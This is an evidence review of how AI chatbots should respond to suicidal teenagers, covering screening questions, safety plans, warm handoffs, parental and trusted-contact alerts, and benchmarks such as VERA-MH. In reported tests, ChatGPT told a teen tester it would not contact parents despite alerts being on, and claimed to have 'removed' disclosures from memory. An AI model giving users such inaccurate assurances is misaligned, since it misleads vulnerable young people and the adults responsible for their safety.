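Acknowledgement can be a single sentence, such as "That sounds exhausting." The evidence for including it comes mostly from the crisis-line studies, where people who felt the helper was concerned did better, though perhaps not because of the concern. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes skilled clinicians as accepting a patient's pain while gently questioning distorted beliefs. If a patient feels like a burden, the clinician might offer to look at the evidence for that together. A chatbot that only accepts the pain risks sounding as if it agrees with such beliefs.

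Asking about suicide matters because many adolescents find it hard to raise the subject themselves, according to *The Impact of COVID on Adolescent Mental Health, Self-Harm and Suicide*, a position paper from the European Academy of Paediatrics. Adults often hesitate to ask because they fear putting the idea into a young person's head.

The best test in minors of the fear that asking about suicide could prompt suicidal thoughts is *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005), a randomised trial with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. Half the students took a survey that included questions about suicide, and the other half took one without them. Two days later, 4.7% of those who had seen the questions reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9% of those who had not. The difference was not statistically significant, and distress was similar in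 the two groups. Among students who had previously attempted suicide, those who saw the questions appeared less suicidal afterwards than those who didn't.

The trial doesn't completely exclude harm. A rough calculation from its figures gives a range from about 0.8 percentage points fewer students with suicidal thoughts to 2.4 points more. But later reviews point the same way:

- Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, pooled 18 studies and found a small fall in suicidal thoughts after people were exposed to questions or other material about suicide. The fall was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults.
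- *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) covers 13 articles and reports no significant harm.
- Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier, in *What's the harm in asking?*, compared people who were asked with people who weren't, across eight studies, and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-harm or distress. They still want more trials with a low risk of bias.

The apparent benefit is less certain than the absence of serious harm. Blades and colleagues compared adolescents' thoughts before and after the questions, and people who feel unusually bad at the first measurement often feel better at the second anyway. None of these studies involved a chatbot, and a question from a researcher who has a plan for what to do next may affect people differently than one from software that then shows a phone number and stops. Still, if a company keeps its chatbot from asking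 because the question might be dangerous, the evidence is against that decision.

### Judging severity and attending to immediate safety

Hospitals have short questionnaires for this step. *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* describes the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, which ask patients aged 10 to 21 four questions about wishing to be dead, thinking their family would be better off if they were dead, recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. A patient who answers yes to any of them is asked a fifth: "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself right now?" The review also draws attention to patients who choose not to answer, so a chatbot shouldn't treat an unanswered question as a no.

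Compared with a longer questionnaire, the four questions caught 96.9% of young patients at risk and correctly cleared 87.6% of the rest. Those are good figures, but they would still produce many false alarms among teenagers who are merely sad. Suppose 1,000 teenagers tell a chatbot they feel low, and 50 of them are at risk:

1. The questions identify 48 of the 50.
2. They also flag 12.4% of the other 950, or about 118.
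3. So only 48 of the 166 flagged teenagers, or 29%, are really at risk.

That is acceptable if a positive answer leads to another kind question, and much less so if it leads to a police visit.

Even careful clinicians can't predict who will attempt suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded an early suicide prevention centre, as estimating that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. They add that people can move towards a crisis and back within one conversation, and that the strongest predictor is past behaviour, which most chatbots have no information about. A chatbot should therefore use severity to decide what to do first, and ask again if the conversation changes.

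Recognising the danger does little good unless the chatbot also plans what to do about it. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that nine chatbots recorded before replying to simulated teenagers. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but left out some of the necessary actions, and 14% when it included all of them. Some of the difference is probably because obvious risks are easier to handle, but the pattern suggests that companies should train chatbots to plan a response as well as to detect risk.

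To assess immediate safety, the chatbot should ask whether the young person intends to act soon, has already been hurt, or is alone. If the young person has a plan, an adult should also put anything dangerous out of reach. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) suggests that ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, has become worse at asking these questions. The charity tested the same 390 mental health prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a referral.

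| Replies to those 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a question | Nearly all | 13% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Offered a hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Suggested a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

One of the test messages came from a teenager whose friend had said goodbye and stopped answering. An obvious question would be where the friend is. The replies were about half as long as before, which probably helps a frightened reader. But they used harder words, and their average reading level rose from eighth grade to nearly tenth.

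OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teenage version isn't necessarily responsible. Or the company may have been trying to make the chatbot less engaging. A year earlier, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) had criticised follow-up questions because they keep teenagers talking to AI. "Do you want to talk more?" and "Are you safe right now?" are both follow-up questions, and a company that suppresses the first could easily suppress the second by accident. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this happened, but a limit meant to prevent dependence could do harm in a crisis this way.

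### What safety planning can do

A safety plan is a short document that a patient and a clinician write together. It lists warning signs, ways of coping, people to turn to, emergency contacts, and steps for keeping dangerous things out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to "call 988" is not a safety plan.

The evidence for such plans in minors is weak. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, found ten studies of safety planning on its own and could pool five of them, with 619 participants. They found no reduction in suicide attempts, with a risk ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no difference. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.12 to 8.88, so the plans could prevent most attempts or increase them almost ninefold, and the five studies are almost no help in judging which. Albaum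 and colleagues also report no significant association with suicidal thoughts, although their confidence interval (0.01 to 0.21) excludes zero. The effect would be tiny in any case, and most of the studies had a moderate to high risk of bias.

Safety plans may disappoint partly because many teenagers don't look at them. *Augmenting Safety Planning With Text Messaging Support for Adolescents* (Czyz, Arango and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which nearly 60% of adolescents had not looked at their plan in the six weeks after leaving hospital. In a study of veterans, safety planning was associated with less suicidal behaviour, but staff also made follow-up calls.

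Czyz and colleagues designed daily texts to remind adolescents of their plans and tested them with 15 patients for a month. The patients generally found the texts acceptable, but liked them less on days when they were angrier than usual. A chatbot could similarly keep a plan available and bring it up at the right moment. It should not present the plan as a proven treatment or make a distressed 14-year-old fill in every section at midnight, when deciding what to do until morning is probably enough.

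### From a phone number to a person

Asking "Could you tell your aunt tonight?" is better than suggesting "a trusted adult", which is easy to ignore. This fits the survey of adults, in which suggestions to contact a friend or relative were associated with actually contacting someone. Too many referrals can also make each one less effective. ChatGPT gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of Common Sense Media's 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though none of the prompts needed them. A teenager who sees crisis resources that often may stop reading them.

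If the young person refuses, the chatbot should ask what is stopping them, an approach that had some success in the trial on Koko. Czyz and colleagues used phrases such as "if you want" and "it's up to you", which suit this step because they leave the teenager some control. In an emergency, the chatbot has to be firmer.

The ideal end to the conversation is a warm handoff, in which the helper connects the person directly to the next one. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research by Anand and Desai (2023) in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. The study measured engagement with mental health services in the same building as a children's clinic. It was correlational, so staff may have given warm handoffs to families who were already more willing to engage. It also doesn't show that warm handoffs reduce suicide attempts,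 though getting a teenager to a first appointment is still valuable.

Researchers already do something similar by phone. In *Leveraging latent profile analysis to synthesize childhood and adolescent risk factors*, interviewers immediately transferred the 46 participants who reported suicidal thoughts to a clinically trained colleague. None of them needed emergency intervention, so the colleague could focus on referrals and safety planning.

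Chatbots can rarely do this. As far as Saltz and Leibowicz knew in early 2026, no major AI company connected users at risk of suicide or self-harm directly to human support. At a Partnership on AI workshop in March, more than 50 researchers, company staff, clinicians and people who had been suicidal identified this handoff as a central and largely unsolved problem. Until companies solve it, a chatbot's nearest substitute is to help the young person write to someone and keep them company until that person replies.

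Sources disagree about how long a chatbot should keep talking with a young person in distress. Saltz and Leibowicz say that ending a conversation immediately and showing a crisis number is "not necessarily" adequate support by clinical standards, and that abandoning someone in a crisis may itself be harmful. They describe a 2025 study by Judd and colleagues in which one openly available model became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk accumulated. Common Sense Media instead says the goal should be a "rapid handoff" to human care, because an empathetic tone can feel helpful while delaying that care.

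The primer's position better suits a teenager who has just refused to call anyone, since a handoff requires someone to take over. But Common Sense Media is right that more conversation isn't a goal in itself. Neither organisation measured what young people did after the conversation ended. An assistant that stays with the teenager until a person answers, and then steps aside, would meet both concerns.

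Most evidence on the last step, returning to the subject, comes from studies of caring contacts. When the teenager next opens the app, a chatbot can ask how things have been, though some state laws may not allow it to message first.

### A conversation with a 15-year-old who refuses a helpline

Suppose a 15-year-old boy is using an assistant for maths homework late at night and types "can't do this anymore". The assistant replies, "That sounds exhausting. Do you mean the homework, or are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" He says he thinks about it sometimes but wouldn't do anything tonight. The assistant thanks him for telling it, and asks whether he has a plan, whether he has hurt himself and whether anyone else is at home. He has no plan, he isn't hurt, and his mother is asleep next door.

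The chatbot tells him he can call or text 988 now. He refuses. "That's up to you," it answers. "What puts you off?" He says he is afraid they would send someone to the house, and that his mother has enough to deal with.

The chatbot should address these two obstacles separately. For the first, it should explain that counsellors mostly talk things through, but can involve emergency services if they think someone is in immediate danger. A promise that this never happens would be false. For the second, it could say, "You're worried about adding to her problems. She might still want to know. Who would be easiest to tell first?"

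He names his aunt. He and the chatbot write a message to her: "I'm having a really bad time and don't want to be alone with it. Can you talk?" He changes a few words and sends it. The chatbot asks him to wake his mother or text 988 if the thoughts get stronger before his aunt replies, and they go back to the maths while he waits. When his aunt rings, the chatbot tells him to go and talk to her. The next afternoon, it asks how things have been since.

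The chatbot needs to be kind in this conversation, because a boy who gets a flat "State your reason for declining" may not mention his mother. It can do this without claiming a feeling or a friendship. If the aunt doesn't answer, he needs someone else to contact. If he says at any point that he might act tonight, the chatbot should stop going along with his refusal, tell him to wake his mother at once and give him the emergency number.

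### Five hard cases

The wording in this table is invented.

| Case | Warm and honest | Overclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Home is unsafe | "You don't deserve that. Is there an adult outside your home you trust?" | "You're safe with me." |
| The user asks for secrecy | "I can't promise nobody will find out, but I can explain who might." | "This stays between us." |
| "Do you care about me?" | "I'm an AI, so I can't care the way a person can. But your safety matters." | "Of course. I'd be lost without you." |
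| Ordinary sadness | "That sounds like a miserable day. What was the worst part?" | "I know exactly how you feel." |
| Age is uncertain | "Nobody should have to handle this alone, whatever their age." | "You're mature enough to get through this yourself." |

Telling a parent is good advice for most teenagers, but it is dangerous for some whose homes are unsafe. One of Common Sense Media's invented users, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, warned the chatbot that contacting him would put her in danger. Under the criteria that Mock and colleagues developed with clinicians, a chatbot should acknowledge the fear without blame, check for immediate danger and suggest a way to get protection that the teenager can use. A school counsellor may be a better first contact than anyone at home. The chatbot shouldn't tell the teenager she is safe, because it can't protect her.

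A chatbot should explain when it would break confidentiality, preferably before a teenager discloses anything. The adolescents in the phone study had signed a form explaining when the researchers would do so. In contrast, ChatGPT told a tester using an account registered to a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents, even though the account had parental alerts switched on. On another account, a tester described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to be joking and asked the chatbot not to tell anyone. It replied, "Okay, I've removed those disclosures from memory", although it also recommended talking to an adult.

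**"Do you care about me?"** Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI prevents its teenage version from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. Common Sense Media wants more restraint and objects to phrases such as "I'm glad you told me" and "I'm concerned that..." because they also imply feelings. They do if read literally, but most people use them as ordinary politeness, and there is no evidence that they make anyone dependent. A company that wants to avoid them could use "It's good that you told someone" with little loss of meaning. The worst answer to "Do you care about me?" would be only to say that AI has no feelings, because a frightened teenager may be asking whether anyone cares.

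**Ordinary sadness.** Most unhappy teenagers are not suicidal, and showing them a crisis banner when they're upset about a lost football match could teach them not to mention their feelings. The European paediatricians treat symptoms that last more than a few weeks as one warning sign of a serious problem. A chatbot can ask how long the sadness has lasted and whether it ever gets so bad that the teenager thinks about suicide. Asking about suicide appears safe, based on the school trial. The chatbot shouldn't diagnose, but chatbots tested by Mock and colleagues failed the criterion on mental health diagnosis in 60% of the relevant cases, even when told that the user was a teenager.

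A chatbot shouldn't need to settle a user's age before it asks about safety or suggests a person to contact. Those steps also suit adults, so a company can make them the default for everyone. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company moves users to the teenage version if it estimates that they are under 18 or they give an age between 13 and 17. But in Common Sense Media's tests, accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched over, despite about 1,000 prompts in the style of a young teenager and replies in which ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13.

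### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI has the best-documented parent alerts among the large AI companies. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to their teenager's can receive an alert when the system detects signs of suicide or self-harm, and in 2026 the company added alerts for eating disorders. Common Sense Media says that some AI mental health apps designed for teenagers phone a parent within 15 minutes.

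For adults there is a separate feature, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes:

1. The user nominates an adult, who must accept within a week.
2. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start the conversation.
3. Trained staff review the case, and OpenAI aims for them to do so in under an hour.
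4. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and includes no transcript.

This is a considerate design, but it is only available to adults. The teenage version alerts a linked parent, so a 15-year-old whose father is violent can't nominate her aunt instead. Letting teenagers add a second adult would be an improvement, though somebody would need to check that the person they added wasn't a boyfriend or a stranger from the internet.

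Whether the parental alerts work is disputed. Common Sense Media's testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly on more than a dozen new linked accounts, for up to an hour, and received no alerts. In two rounds of testing that lasted weeks, they received four alerts. Two came within an hour of the first serious disclosure, one came after three hours, and one came after three days. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on what a teenager has just said.

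OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI told the testers that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. Some of the test accounts were newer than that, but the older ones produced no alerts either, so the delay can't explain the whole result. Four alerts are too few to establish that history triggers them.

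Many families will never use the feature. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points to social media, where parental controls did little for most households because parents found them confusing or never set them up. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, teenagers can also unlink their accounts, although their parents are told.

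The adult version has similar problems. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter and a colleague looked for Trusted Contact and found that ChatGPT didn't mention it to a new user. When they asked about it, ChatGPT first suggested they were thinking of another app. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs peer support groups for suicidal people, told NPR that members liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while they could think clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people to choose one if they already believe they are a burden.

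The strongest objection to alerts is that they may stop teenagers from confiding at all. Mock and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fox and others in which adolescents often feared that telling a professional would lead to a call to their parents. This is a good reason to expect alerts to deter some teenagers, but the finding concerns human professionals. No published experiment appears to have measured whether alerts make minors disclose less to a chatbot.

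A hypothetical example shows how much an alert's reliability matters. Suppose 50 teenagers would tell a chatbot without alerts that they are suicidal, and 10% of them would then tell an adult, so adults would find out about five of them.

- If alerts reach a parent in half of cases, and 10% of the remaining teenagers tell an adult themselves, an adult finds out about 55% of those who disclose. Alerts then inform more adults unless disclosures fall from 50 to about nine.
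- If alerts reach a parent in only 2% of cases, an adult finds out about 11.8% of those who disclose. A fall from 50 to 42 is enough to cancel the benefit.

The example doesn't distinguish a violent father from a kind one or include any good the lost conversations would have done. But it suggests that the worst alert is one that teenagers have heard of and that rarely works. Warning the teenager before an alert goes out, as OpenAI does for adults, would at least give her a chance to tell someone first.

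### How researchers evaluate replies

Most evaluations now use simulated conversations. In VERA-MH, a test from the mental health company Spring Health, one chatbot plays a user at risk of suicide while another responds. A language model judges the responses, and its judgments contribute to an overall rating. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians guided the design of the simulated users, who vary in risk and in how readily they disclose. A validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), compared the automated scores with clinicians' ratings and found support for the test's reliability. The clinicians also came from Spring Health, so an independent check would be useful.

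Testing longer conversations matters because chatbots can start well and deteriorate, but many "multi-turn" tests are short. *DistressBench* (2026) has 718 tasks about suicide and self-harm, of which 299 contain one user message and 416 contain exactly three. It scores how a chatbot handles distress rather than whether it refuses. However, its rankings are sensitive to reply length, and its clinical safety labels for individual turns proved unreliable. Mock and colleagues allowed up to 20 exchanges, which is closer to the length of a real evening's conversation but much shorter than months of use.

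The failure rate can also fall sharply while few replies fully meet a criterion. When Mock and colleagues told chatbots to avoid fostering emotional dependence in teenagers, the failure rate on that criterion dropped from 54% to 15%, but the share of replies that only partly met it rose from 42% to 67%. By subtraction, the share that fully met it rose only from 4% to 18%.

Some tests score tone. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) lists empathy and validation among the qualities the project set out to assess, although its first phase concentrates on clinical safety. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the MentalBench scale, which has separate ratings for practical support and emotional response. In a 2025 study that Saltz and Leibowicz describe, Santos and colleagues checked six chatbots for five behaviours: acknowledging the risk, expressing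 empathy, encouraging the user to seek help, giving specific resources and inviting the user to continue. Few consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open.

None of these tests measures whether anyone gets help afterwards, because the teenagers in them are simulated. They give high scores to replies that clinicians, or models imitating clinicians, think should work. That is a reasonable way to catch dangerous replies, but it can't show whether warmer replies make young people more likely to seek help. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign consenting young people to replies that differ only in warmth, with clinicians on call, and ask them a few days later whether they had told anyone.
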